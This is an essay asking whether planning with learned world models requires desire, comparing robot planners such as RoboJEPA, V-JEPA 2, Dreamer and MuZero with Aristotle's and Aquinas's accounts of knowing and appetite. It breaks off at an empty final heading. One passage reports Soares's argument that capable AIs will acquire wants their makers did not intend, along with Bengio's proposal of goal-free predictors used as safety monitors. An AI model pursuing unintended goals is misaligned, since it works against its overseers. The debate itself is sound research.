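# Does Planning with a Learned World Model Require Desire?

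## The question and its basic terms

An agent (an animal, person, robot or program) can learn to predict the results of its actions. It can then plan by predicting the outcome of each available action, comparing those outcomes and taking the action with the best one. Engineers build robots and game-playing programs that plan this way, and psychologists use the same process to explain some of what rats and people do. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether a clear view of an outcome can by itself move an agent to act, or whether the agent must also desire the outcome. Learned planners bear on that dispute because an engineer can remove or replace one part of the planner at a time and see what the agent still does.

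*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Meta and the Mila institute that predicts how a scene will change under a robot's actions. It was trained on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. At each step, the network takes in recent camera views, the robot's own position and a proposed action, and outputs a compressed numerical description of the next scene, called its "features". It can predict many steps ahead by using its own output as input. Training penalised only the gap between predicted and actual features, so failed grasps were as useful for training as successful ones. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced the network's forerunner, which was trained on under 62 hours of video of one type of robot arm, including failures, with no labels for reward, task or success.

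Suppose such a robot stands in front of a cup. The network can predict the scene after the gripper closes on the cup, after it knocks the cup over, or after it does nothing. It computes all these predictions in the same way, and they don't by themselves move the arm. Zholus and colleagues therefore supply a photograph of the scene as it should look at the end. The system converts the photograph into features, searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to those features, and then acts. Given a photograph of an overturned cup, it would use the same predictor to knock the cup over. The arm needs something in addition to predictions before it moves, and the disagreement is over what that addition amounts to.

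### Terms

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company World Labs, describes the loop that the technical terms belong to. The *state* is a complete description of the world at a given moment. An *observation* is the agent's partial view of the world, and an *action* is what the agent does in response.

A *world model* is a learned predictor of what state or observation follows from a state and an action. Unlike a plain forecast, its predictions depend on the action, so it can be used to answer questions such as "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?", an example from the survey *World Models* (2026). *Planning* means choosing actions by comparing the outcomes a world model predicts for them. A *policy* is a rule that maps an agent's situation to an action, and it need not involve planning. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light out of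 habit follows a policy without comparing outcomes.

*Reward* is the number that scores each of an agent's steps. For chess, a designer might set it at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Engineers use reward to train agents, and some agents also predict it while they plan. Since nearly every move scores 0, reward gives little guidance in the middle of a game. A *value function* helps there by giving a learned estimate of the total future reward the agent can expect from a state or action. In symbols, the value of a state s is V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the average over the futures that may follow s, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

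All these numbers matter only for how they rank the agent's choices. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it expresses. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the agent's best choices.

An agent's *evaluator* is whatever part of it ranks predicted outcomes. It may be a reward model (a learned predictor of reward), a value function, a cost function or a distance to a goal. RoboJEPA's evaluator is a distance. It adds up the feature-by-feature differences between the predicted final scene and the goal photograph, and ranks the outcome with the smallest total first. RoboJEPA is a *goal-conditioned agent*, meaning that it takes its goal as an input and could take a different one.

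A *representation*, finally, is a state inside a system that stands for something else and can be wrong about it, as a map can show a street in the wrong place. RoboJEPA's features represent the table and the cup. A representation can be very accurate without favouring anything, just as a good map of a town can have no destination marked on it.

In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a world model from a planner. They treat the model as descriptive and the planner as normative, and they place reward and policy outside the model. Their example of a model on its own is a weather emulator, which has no planner and presumably no preferences. The distinction is between roles, which do not always correspond to separate parts of a system. As Chu and colleagues acknowledge, designers often train the dynamics and the policy together.

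### Three questions

People who argue about planning and desire tend to conflate three claims: that planning requires a way to rank outcomes, that a separate component must do the ranking, and that the ranking is a desire belonging to the agent.

Planning, as defined above, almost automatically involves ranking, because comparing outcomes to choose one means ranking them. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the ranking contributes. It tested robot models that generate candidate actions together with predictions of their visible results, sampling several candidates from the same starting state. Picking a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. Picking the one whose real outcome turned out best, which is possible only in hindsight, succeeded 79.2% of the time. The scoring methods the researchers tried missed much of that improvement, perhaps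 partly because the predictions need not show how the candidates' results would differ. A robot with a good policy can often succeed without ranking outcomes, as the 68.9% figure shows, though it is then not planning.

Even if something must rank the outcomes, the ranking can happen in different parts of the system. In *Semantic World Models* (2025), it is separate from the world model. The model outputs answers to questions such as "is the gripper touching the block", and a separate list gives the questions, desired answers and weights for each task. Without the list, the model can still answer questions. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) takes a different approach, using models of RoboJEPA's family. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the method trains the feature space so that the distance between two scenes approximates a value function. The planner still needs a goal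 and measures the distance to it, but the features the model uses for prediction now largely determine which scenes count as closer to success. An engineer could hardly remove that ranking without retraining the model.

*H-JEPA* (2026) describes this family of systems as having "no reward model", unlike systems such as Dreamer and MuZero, which plan or learn using a reward or value signal. The description is accurate but can mislead, because distance to a goal photograph is also an evaluator.

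Having a separate evaluator is also not enough to give an agent a desire of its own. Suppose a travel agent books flights using a card on which a client has listed preferences: an aisle seat, no stopovers and a price under £400. The card is separate from her knowledge of flights, and she uses it to rank the options, but the preferences are the client's. RoboJEPA's goal photograph plays a similar role for the robot. The travel agent, however, also has desires of her own, such as keeping the client, that explain why she uses the card. Much of the dispute is about whether the robot has, or needs, anything like those desires.

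### Representing a goal and having one

A novelist who describes a burglary has to know what the thief wants. She works out which window he would try, where he would look for the jewels and when he would give up. She may plan the theft more carefully than a real thief would, but she represents the thief's goal of stealing the jewels without having it herself.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the comparison with an author to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which first learn to predict text. In one example, a model continues a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has been quietly seeking the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants, but the continuation is no evidence that the model itself wants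 the job. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to ascribe goals to Linda and David but may be fraught to ascribe them to the model. Further training refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agency outside that character.

The novelist and the thief have the same jewels in mind, so the content of the representation cannot be what separates the two cases. Abel and Ho describe goals as representations that control behaviour. They direct an agent towards actions likely to achieve the goal, and they combine with whatever the agent learns along the way. On learning that the window has an alarm, the thief tries the door, while the novelist rewrites a paragraph. RoboJEPA is a simple example of the same distinction. It turns the present camera image and the goal photograph into the same kind of features, and only their place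 in the calculation makes the photograph the goal.

It may take very little to give a representation that place. A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a proposal for AI without goals of its own, observed that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player once someone labels its outputs as moves. The observation is right, but the example works because classifying moves by quality already ranks them. A program that only predicted the position after each move would not indicate which move to play.

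### Two senses of wanting

A looser use of "want" ignores all of this. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, counts an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is *behavioural wanting*, and it involves no claim about what goes on inside the AI. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might well begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. In the other sense, a want is an internal state that causes behaviour, so changing that state without changing the agent's knowledge would change what the agent does.

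Desire and behavior can vary independently. A person can want a cigarette for years and never light one. Behavior can also become more persistent without a stronger desire, as it did in RoboJEPA. Versions with 2 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) kept the gripper closed after grasping an object and finished the task, while smaller versions often opened it by accident and dropped the object. All versions ranked outcomes by distance to a goal photograph, and the larger ones did better because they predicted outcomes better, although someone watching the arms might credit them with more determination.

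Whether a system wants something in the behavioural sense also depends on which obstacles one counts. Soares attributes a kind of behavioural wanting to a chess program because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves. A commenter on his post replied that the program will do nothing to stop a person who flips the board over.

Even a clear pattern in behaviour may not show which inner state produced it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grid mazes, one of which contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It may have had something like an aim of collecting keys, or it may only have learned from text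 to expect, mistakenly, that a key in a maze will matter. The moves fit both accounts, and Arghal and colleagues argue for examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside a system will settle such cases either, because someone must first decide what counts as wanting. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with no cheese, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering aimlessly. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. That seems too strong, because we can have good evidence that a mouse wants something in a particular corner of the maze without knowing exactly what it wants.

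Whether skill at planning comes with aims matters a great deal for AI. Soares argues that it largely does. He expects an AI that can finish long tasks in a surprising world to have wants in the behavioural sense, and probably not quite the ones its makers intended. If he is right, and if good enough prediction brings planning with it, then a capable predictor is dangerous by nature. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that understanding can be separated from goals, and that people can design, inspect or leave out the goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that the laws of physics have no preferences among states of the world, and that a very good simulator of them would be trustworthy for that reason, since deliberate harm takes an intention as well as a capability. In a 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist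 AI*, he proposed using such predictors as monitors that reject dangerous outputs from other AI systems. The monitor would still need a standard for what to reject. A listener at the 2025 talk remarked that another agent in the system would have to know something about human values, and asked how the predictor would fit in. Bengio called it one building block, and added that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, which he hoped would be democratic.

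## How a planner turns predictions into a choice

### The planning loop

A robot that plans with a world model repeats one short cycle. *V-JEPA 2* gives the details for an arm that has to grasp a cup:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into features.
2. A search procedure proposes 800 candidate actions at random. Each is a list of seven numbers for how far the gripper should move, turn, and open or close.
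3. The world model predicts the features of the scene that would follow each candidate.
4. The evaluator gives each predicted scene a score.
5. The search procedure picks out the candidates with the best scores and proposes new ones that resemble them. After ten rounds of predicting, scoring and picking, it settles on one action.
6. The arm carries out that action.
7. The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

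One pass through the cycle took about 16 seconds. In these trials the planner looked only one action ahead. Planners for longer tasks propose sequences of actions but still carry out only the first before replanning. Prediction errors add up over a sequence, and planning again from a new image corrects them.

The world model does only the third step. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist whose ideas V-JEPA 2 builds on, describes a world model's job as "state, action, next state" in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with Manyika. He adds that to plan with such a model, one also has to specify a target state.

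V-JEPA 2 searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, which draws its first candidates from bell curves centred on zero (no movement), then narrows the curves and shifts them towards the candidates that scored best. If the evaluator gave every candidate the same score, there would be no best candidates to shift towards, and the arm would make small random movements at most, however accurate the world model's predictions were.

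### Two rooms

For example, an agent in a corridor can go left or right. Its world model predicts that going left leads to a warm room with probability 0.9 and a cold room with probability 0.1, while going right leads to a warm room with probability 0.2 and a cold room with probability 0.8.

To choose a direction, the agent also needs a score for each room, because these probabilities don't determine which way it should go, even if they are exactly right. An action's expected score is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. If a warm room scores 1 and a cold room scores 0, the expected score of going left is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

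| Score for warm | Score for cold | Expected score, left | Expected score, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Left |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The predictions are the same in every row, and better predictions wouldn't determine the choice either. If the agent learned that going left leads to the warm room with probability 0.99, going left would become a better way to get warm and a worse way to get cold.

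The same holds for world models of any size. Mathematicians describe an environment without goals as a *controlled Markov process*, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model the same way, without reward, as a mapping T: S × A → Π(S), where Π(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. Asking for the best action makes sense only after a reward function is added, which turns the process into a *Markov decision process*. Reversing the sign of the reward function makes the best action the worst one but leaves the states, actions and transitions unchanged. So unless all actions tie, no rule that uses only states, actions and transitions can pick the best action under both reward functions.

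An agent could score its actions using only its predictions, without any reference to warmth, but the predictions don't determine which scoring rule it should use. If the rule favours the more predictable result, the agent goes left, since 0.9 is closer to certainty than 0.8. A rule favouring the less predictable result would be just as easy to write. LeCun describes curiosity in roughly this way, with the agent trying actions whose results are uncertain, observing what happens and correcting its model. An agent that treated the odds in the corridor as uncertainty of that kind would go right. Other designs build the wanted outcome into the prediction. *VJEPA* does this by multiplying the predicted distribution by a second one weighted towards the goal, so the ranking comes from the second distribution.

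### Planning towards a photograph

In V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls robots, the evaluator is little more than a subtraction. The planner looks for the actions that minimise this quantity, which the researchers call an energy:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z stands for the features of the current image, z_g for the features of the goal photograph, s for the position of the gripper, and the a's for the proposed actions. P is the world model's prediction of the scene after T actions. The double bars with a small 1 mean the L1 distance, the same sum of feature-by-feature differences that RoboJEPA uses.

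Meta's researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it fill in hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained the predictor, which has about 300 million parameters, on unlabelled robot video.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached the position shown in the goal photograph. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. Octo, a robot policy that learned by imitating demonstrations, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and never grasped the box. When the task was to pick an object up and put it somewhere else, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. For this task, the researchers helped the planner by supplying three photographs, which showed the object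 in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner used the first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. At each switch, the arm began working towards a different goal, although the world model had not changed.

Zholus and colleagues gave RoboJEPA only the final photograph. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, grasped the object in 67% of trials and lifted it in 50%, but picked it up and placed it in only 27%. The two sets of trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the lack of intermediate photographs probably explains some of the difficulty, since the planner had to find the whole sequence without them.

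The photograph is a goal only because of its place in the calculation. The distance measure is not specific to goals either, since RoboJEPA uses the L1 distance in both training and planning. In training, it measures the gap between a predicted scene and the scene the camera later recorded, and the training procedure reduces that gap by adjusting the model. In planning, it measures the gap between a predicted scene and the photograph, and the search reduces that gap by changing the actions, which in turn change the world.

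### Designs that predict reward

A photograph suits a task that ends in one particular arrangement of objects. It is less useful in a game where points build up over time, so designers usually rely on reward there. The Dreamer family of agents uses reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version, whose world model includes a dynamics predictor, which outputs the next internal state, and a reward predictor, which outputs the reward. Both take the same internal state as input. A decoder also has to reconstruct the camera image from that state, so the state must hold all the information about the image, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out. This includes details that make no difference to the reward.

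Dreamer uses two further networks to choose actions. A value network estimates the total future reward, and an actor network learns to pick actions that lead to high estimates. Both learn from sequences of events that the world model generates, which the researchers call imagination. Dreamer therefore compares predicted outcomes only during training. Afterwards the actor goes straight from situation to action, like the driver who brakes at a red light out of habit.

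The fourth version, from 2025, learned about the world and about reward at different times. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), the designers trained the world model on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, which included the players' keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it in imagination, using reward functions for particular Minecraft tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that the resulting agent was the first to obtain diamonds in the game purely from recorded play. The designers could have used the same world model with other reward functions to train an agent for a different task.

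MuZero's parts are much harder to separate. The program, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plays chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and Atari video games. It turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. For each move it considers, it computes the next hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, the value of the resulting position, and the policy, meaning which moves look worth trying next. A search then uses these predictions to compare lines of play. Training corrects only these three predictions and doesn't require the hidden state to match the board, so the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

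In the corridor example, the rooms could differ in colour as well as temperature, with only warmth earning a reward. A model like Dreamer's would have to represent the colours to reconstruct the image, but a model like MuZero's could leave them out because they don't affect reward, value or policy. If the engineer then decided to reward blue rooms instead, the Dreamer agent would need a new reward predictor, value network and actor, but its world model would already distinguish blue rooms from red ones. The MuZero agent might have to learn that distinction from scratch.

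MuZero ranks its moves using separate outputs for reward and value. But the same quantities supplied the training signal for its model of the game. Without them, the model could not have been trained, so removing them would not leave a neutral model that someone could combine with different aims.

### A module for cost

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's design for an autonomous agent with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts what may follow, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. The cost module computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort", and the agent acts to keep that number low over the long run.

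The cost module has two parts. Its *intrinsic cost* measures immediate trouble, such as damage to the machine, and designers fix it in advance so that learning can't alter it. Its *critic* learns to predict how high the intrinsic cost will be later. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) likens the intrinsic cost to basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger, and attributes changes in the critic to culture, norms and other people. Even if the world model predicted a fall down the stairs in perfect detail, the prediction wouldn't affect the agent's behaviour until the cost module assigned it a cost.

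Even here, the division may not last through training. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change anywhere in the system would alter the cost. That makes it easy to search for good actions. It also means the cost can be used to train the other modules, and a world model trained partly in this way might represent things that raise the cost in more detail than things that don't. It is hard to say how much this would matter, because the design was a proposal and Meta AI listed the training of the critic and the configurator among the problems still to solve. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the kind of predictor LeCun had in mind, but it has only the goal photograph and nothing like an intrinsic cost.

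### When distance to the goal misleads

Distance to a photograph is a convenient evaluator but can be a bad one. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied a small model called LeWM on a task in which a dot has to move through a doorway into another room. The planner succeeded in 91% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, but in only 27% when it was 75 steps away. In every failed trial they examined, the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal. The features of that region were closer to the goal's than those of the places around it, so every way out increased the measured distance.

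To test whether the predictions were at fault, the researchers replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction correct. Success at 75 steps fell from 24% to 19% in the 100 cases used for this test. When they kept the learned world model and changed only the measure of distance, success at 75 steps rose to 95%. The new measure links the features of each training image to those of its nearest neighbours and then finds the shortest route along the links, much as one would measure a walk along the streets rather than in a straight line. Trying four times as many candidate actions with the old measure added at most about three percentage points.

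A planner with imperfect predictions and a good ranking thus did far better than one with perfect predictions and a poor ranking. But even with the new measure and perfect predictions, the planner succeeded in only 36% of cases when it had to push a T-shaped block to a distant goal. This may be because a gripper or pusher just short of an object looks almost the same as one touching it, although the next action will have very different results.

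An agent can also learn a better ranking from experience. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, froze the encoder and the world model and trained a small extra network that adjusts the features only when the planner measures distance to the goal. The network learned mainly from the order of images in successful runs, on the assumption that later images are usually closer to success. They began training with starting points near the goal, where plain distance already worked, and moved outwards. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task of their own, and from 82% to 96% in a maze. In the 23 two-room cases where a wall stood directly between the ball and the goal, the planner solved 4 with plain distance and 22 with the learned measure. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) also trained a measure on the order of events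 without changing the model, and concluded that the choice of measure plays an important part in how well such planners work.

These networks learn something close to a value function. If an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, and later points count as much as earlier ones, the value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining. A state just across a wall from the goal has a low value when the route around the wall is long, even though it may look almost like the goal.

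Plain distance still works in some conditions. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their features to match measured physical quantities such as position and speed. With goals 25 steps away, their planner used plain distance and succeeded in 100% of trials in the two-room task and 98% in the block-pushing task. Better long-range prediction can also solve part of the problem. Zholus and colleagues placed a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its target. After they trained the RoboJEPA models to predict ten steps at a time instead of two, the larger models planned a way around the appliance, while the smallest models left the arm stuck on the wrong side. When predictions extend past the detour, the end of the detour scores better than its beginning, so even a crude ranking may be good enough.

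### Where the ranking can sit

Every planner described above has to search for solutions and check whether a proposed solution is good. LeCun says that an intelligent machine needs a separate component for each job, but that doesn't follow from having to do both.

*Progress-JEPA* (2026) tried both arrangements with the same information about progress, extracted from recorded runs. In one, the planner used that information as a separate score. In the other, training used that information to shape the features, and the planner went back to plain distance. The separate score helped more where walls and routes determine progress, while the retrained features helped more in tasks that involve touching objects. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) combines the two, using a learned score to shape the encoder during training and to rank predicted sequences during planning.

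*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* merges value and prediction most thoroughly. Its best results came from training the encoder for value alone and adding the predictor afterwards. The success rate in a maze was 63%, compared with 54% for an encoder trained on prediction. Training the encoder for both together lowered the rate to 43%, so merging the two jobs can reduce performance. In the successful version, though, only the goal and the formula for the distance between two lists of numbers remain outside the encoder.

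Planning therefore requires something that ranks outcomes, since any of these planners would have no basis for choosing if all outcomes scored the same, but the ranking does not require a separate part. A trained planner could have a goal even if none of its components looks like one, because the ranking may be in the features themselves. Observing which predicted outcomes the planner acts to bring about would be a better test than looking for a goal component.

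## Why the scholastics made knowing and wanting two powers

Long before anyone built a planner, philosophers noticed that knowledge alone does not produce action. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle asks what makes an animal move from place to place and answers by elimination. The cause can't be the capacity for nutrition and growth, because plants have that and stay where they are. It can't be perception, because some animals perceive but never leave one spot.

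Aristotle also rejects thinking, though he has more reason to consider it. People can think of something terrifying without feeling fear. A weak-willed man can conclude that he should leave a party but still stay. A doctor who knows how to heal isn't always healing, so her knowledge can't fully explain why she heals when she does. Appetite also seems insufficient, since people who resist temptation have an appetite they don't act on.

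Aristotle avoids this last problem by counting wish, the kind of desire that accompanies reasoning, as a form of appetite. Someone who turns down a second drink is then following one appetite against another, and "mind is never found producing movement without appetite". This conclusion is hard to test because, if every reasoned action automatically includes a wish, no example of a person acting on reason alone could count against it. The doctor's case doesn't settle the question, since another piece of knowledge, such as the news that a patient has arrived, may prompt her to start work. The man at the party is better evidence because he seems to know everything relevant and still doesn't leave.

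In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that thought itself "moves nothing" unless it is practical and aims at an end. Practical thought starts from something the agent wants and works back to something the agent can do now. In *De Motu Animalium*, his example is someone who wants a coat, needs B to have the coat and A to have B, and so begins by getting A. This reasoning needs premises about what is good and premises about what is possible, which is close to the division between an evaluator and a world model. It also needs an outcome that is still open, and Aristotle remarks that nobody chooses to have sacked Troy because the past can't be changed.

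Aristotle traces movement back past the appetite to its object, though some modern readers find in these texts the view later associated with David Hume, that action requires a desire as well as a belief. For Aristotle, water starts the process when an animal sees or imagines it, and the water itself doesn't have to move. But a thirsty animal and a sated one can see the same water, and only the thirsty one drinks. A major question for Aristotle's medieval readers was how much the known object contributes to movement and how much the appetite adds.

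### From seeing the wolf to running away

The scholastics were the philosophers and theologians of the medieval universities. The most influential of them was Thomas Aquinas, who died in 1274. In his *Summa theologiae*, he uses *apprehension* for taking in an object by sense or intellect, and *appetite* for an inclination towards or away from an object. In his account, an animal apprehends a thing and estimates whether it is suitable or harmful. Appetite follows the estimate, and movement follows appetite.

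The standard example is a sheep that sees a wolf and runs away. Perler notes in *Why is the Sheep afraid of the Wolf* that it comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna. Aquinas takes it up in *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished?* and argues that the sheep runs because the wolf is its natural enemy, whatever the wolf's colour or shape. If animals responded only to pleasant and unpleasant sensations, the sheep would have no reason to run, and a bird would have no reason to collect straw, which is useful for a nest but not pleasant to the senses.

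Eyes detect colour and shape but can't detect enmity or usefulness, so Aquinas credits animals with an *estimative power* that can. It is one of his four inner senses. Of the other three, the common sense compares what the separate senses detect, such as whiteness and sweetness, imagination stores what the senses receive, and memory stores the estimates. In people, a *cogitative power* replaces the estimative one and works by comparing cases, while animals estimate by instinct. *A Forgotten Sense, the Cogitative according to St. Thomas Aquinas* (Peghaire, 1943) studies the cogitative power in depth. Perler asks whether a sheep could discover that a shepherd had tamed the wolf, and stop being afraid. Aquinas's wording suggests that it couldn't, because he thinks a sheep can by nature judge wolves in only one way.

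Aquinas places the estimative power among the senses, so for him recognising the wolf as dangerous is still a kind of apprehension, while the fear and the urge to run belong to appetite. The same distinction would split a planner's evaluator in two. In RoboJEPA, computing the distance to the goal photograph corresponds to estimation, and the preference for small distances is the nearest thing to an appetite. If an engineer reversed that preference, the arm would move away from the pictured scene on the basis of exactly the same distances.

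The division between knowing and wanting is less clear in animals. A zoologist can judge that a wolf is dangerous to sheep without wanting to run. To be moved to run, a sheep must register the wolf as dangerous to itself, and perhaps no animal could do that unless it already had some inclination to stay alive. Aquinas partly agrees, since he accepts that appetite can influence the estimate it is supposed to follow. Aquinas Online's *Rational Appetite (Will)* collects passages in which he observes that some things seem good to an angry man that don't seem good to him when he is calm. Elsewhere in the *Summa theologiae* he compares the way passion affects judgement to the way the tongue's condition affects taste.

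Aquinas's most direct statement that representing a thing is not enough to move the appetite is in the article *Whether the will is moved by the intellect?*. (By *will* he means the appetite that follows intellect, as an animal's fear follows its senses.) An objector argues that imagining a thing sometimes affects us no more than a picture of it would, so the intellect doesn't move the will either. Aquinas accepts the observation and replies that imagining a form "without estimation of fitness or harmfulness" moves no appetite, and that grasping a truth without seeing anything good in it doesn't move the will. But he rejects the conclusion because the practical intellect, unlike the speculative intellect, presents things as good.

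Even the judgement that something is good may be too general to move anyone to act. In a passage on Aristotle that Aquinas Online quotes, Aquinas imagines someone who believes that children ought to honour their parents. The belief leads to action only when he also judges that he is a son and ought to honour his parent here and now.

### Why appetite is a power of its own

*Of The Appetitive Powers In General* explains why something must come between the sheep's perception of the wolf as harmful and its running away. Aquinas claims that every form, meaning whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is, brings an inclination with it. Fire, for example, tends to rise and to set other things alight because it is fire. A thing without knowledge has only its own form, and Aquinas calls the inclination that follows from it *natural appetite*. An animal with senses also takes in the forms of other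 things, as the sheep takes in the wolf's without becoming a wolf. He argues that it therefore needs a further inclination, supplied by the appetitive power, so that it can desire what it apprehends.

One objection is that appetite is too common to be a special power, since even lifeless things have some inclination. Aquinas replies that animals have appetite in a higher way, because theirs responds to what they know. Another objection is that we desire the same things we know, so one power should be enough for both. Aquinas replies that powers differ when they concern different aspects of things, even if the things are the same. He says that we know a thing as something sensible or intelligible and desire it as suitable or good.

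The remaining objection is that each power already tends towards its own object, as sight does towards visible things and hearing towards sounds. An animal's desires might then be nothing more than these tendencies, with no need for a separate power of desiring. Aquinas grants that each power has a natural appetite for what suits it. But he replies that an animal also desires things "simply as suitable to the animal", and none of its other powers has what suits the whole animal as its object.

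When a sheep sees a wolf in good light, its sight has exactly the kind of object that sight is for. All its senses could work perfectly and the wolf could still eat it. Similarly, one could loosely say that training gives a world model an inclination towards accurate prediction, but that inclination gives a robot no reason to keep a cup from falling.

Aquinas's reply shows that the good of the whole animal differs from the good of each of its parts. It doesn't quite show that the animal needs an additional power, because a direct connection from the estimate of danger to the legs might serve the whole animal just as well. He needs his principle that different aspects require different powers to reach that conclusion. He gives further support in *Question 59. The will of the angels*, where he argues that knowing brings a thing into the mind in some way, while willing goes out towards the thing,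 and that no creature could do both with one power. He adds that angels know both good and bad things but will only good ones.

These arguments support a difference between two activities better than a difference between two parts. Aquinas says that intellect and will are one and the same nature in God, because God already contains all good and has nothing outside himself to seek. So he thinks a single undivided thing can both know and will, but that creatures need two powers to do so because their good lies partly outside them.

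### The claim that every mind has a will

Aquinas separates the will from the intellect, but he holds that every being with an intellect also has a will. In *Whether there is will in God?* he argues that everything tends towards its natural form when it lacks that form and rests in it when it has it. A being with an intellect is disposed in the same way towards the good it understands, and this disposition is its will. In the question on angels he arranges things by how much they know. Plants and stones incline towards good without knowledge. Animals perceive particular goods, such as something sweet, and incline towards them. A being with an intellect understands goodness in general, so it inclines towards good in general.

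The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every form brings an inclination with it.
2. A mind takes in the forms of the things it understands.
3. So every mind has an inclination that follows from what it understands, and this is a will.

But "form" means something different in each premise. The form of fire makes a thing burn and rise. A person who understands fire has that form in mind but doesn't burn or rise. Aquinas makes a similar point about a builder in *Question Twenty-Three* of his disputed questions on truth. The plan of a house in the builder's mind is "of itself not disposed any more to existence than to non-existence". Aquinas uses this to explain why the builder is free to build or not, but it also means that the inclination to build has to come from the builder, not the plan.

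A further premise about natures connects knowing to wanting. *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, states it this way: every being seeks to perfect itself and preserve its own existence. If this is true, a being that understands things will be inclined towards whatever it understands as good for it. Without this premise, a mind could have accurate plans and no inclination to carry any of them out.

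The *Summa contra Gentiles* offers four arguments that intellectual beings have wills. One is the argument from the appetite found in all things, with the example of a stone that "desires to be below". The others depend on assumptions that someone who doubts the conclusion need not accept:

- Things that others move must depend on things that move themselves, and intellectual beings, as the highest creatures, must be self-movers. This assumes that a high place in creation brings the power to act.
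- An intellectual being produces for itself the idea it acts on, as a craftsman does, and so is master of what it does. This assumes that it acts. A being that only understood would produce ideas and leave them there.
- An appetite must match the power that moves it, so an intellect that can grasp everything must go with an appetite that extends to everything. This tells us how wide the appetite would be if there were one.

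So the argument depends mostly on the general claim about natures, which is hard to accept in the form Aquinas gave it. Physics explains why stones fall without supposing that they seek the ground. The claim is much more plausible for living things, which feed, heal and protect themselves. Restricted to them, it supports only the narrower conclusion that any living thing with understanding also has inclinations that its understanding can direct. The argument doesn't apply to a mind that has no good of its own, if there can be such a mind. Thomists today who write about machines therefore have to decide whether a machine has a nature in the relevant sense.

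Aquinas would agree with Bengio, who proposes a predictor without goals, that understanding an outcome differs from wanting it, however accurate the understanding is. But he would deny that anything could understand in the full sense and want nothing. A defender of the proposal could answer that the predictor doesn't understand in that sense, or that it does but lacks the kind of nature that wanting requires.

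### The arrow and the archer

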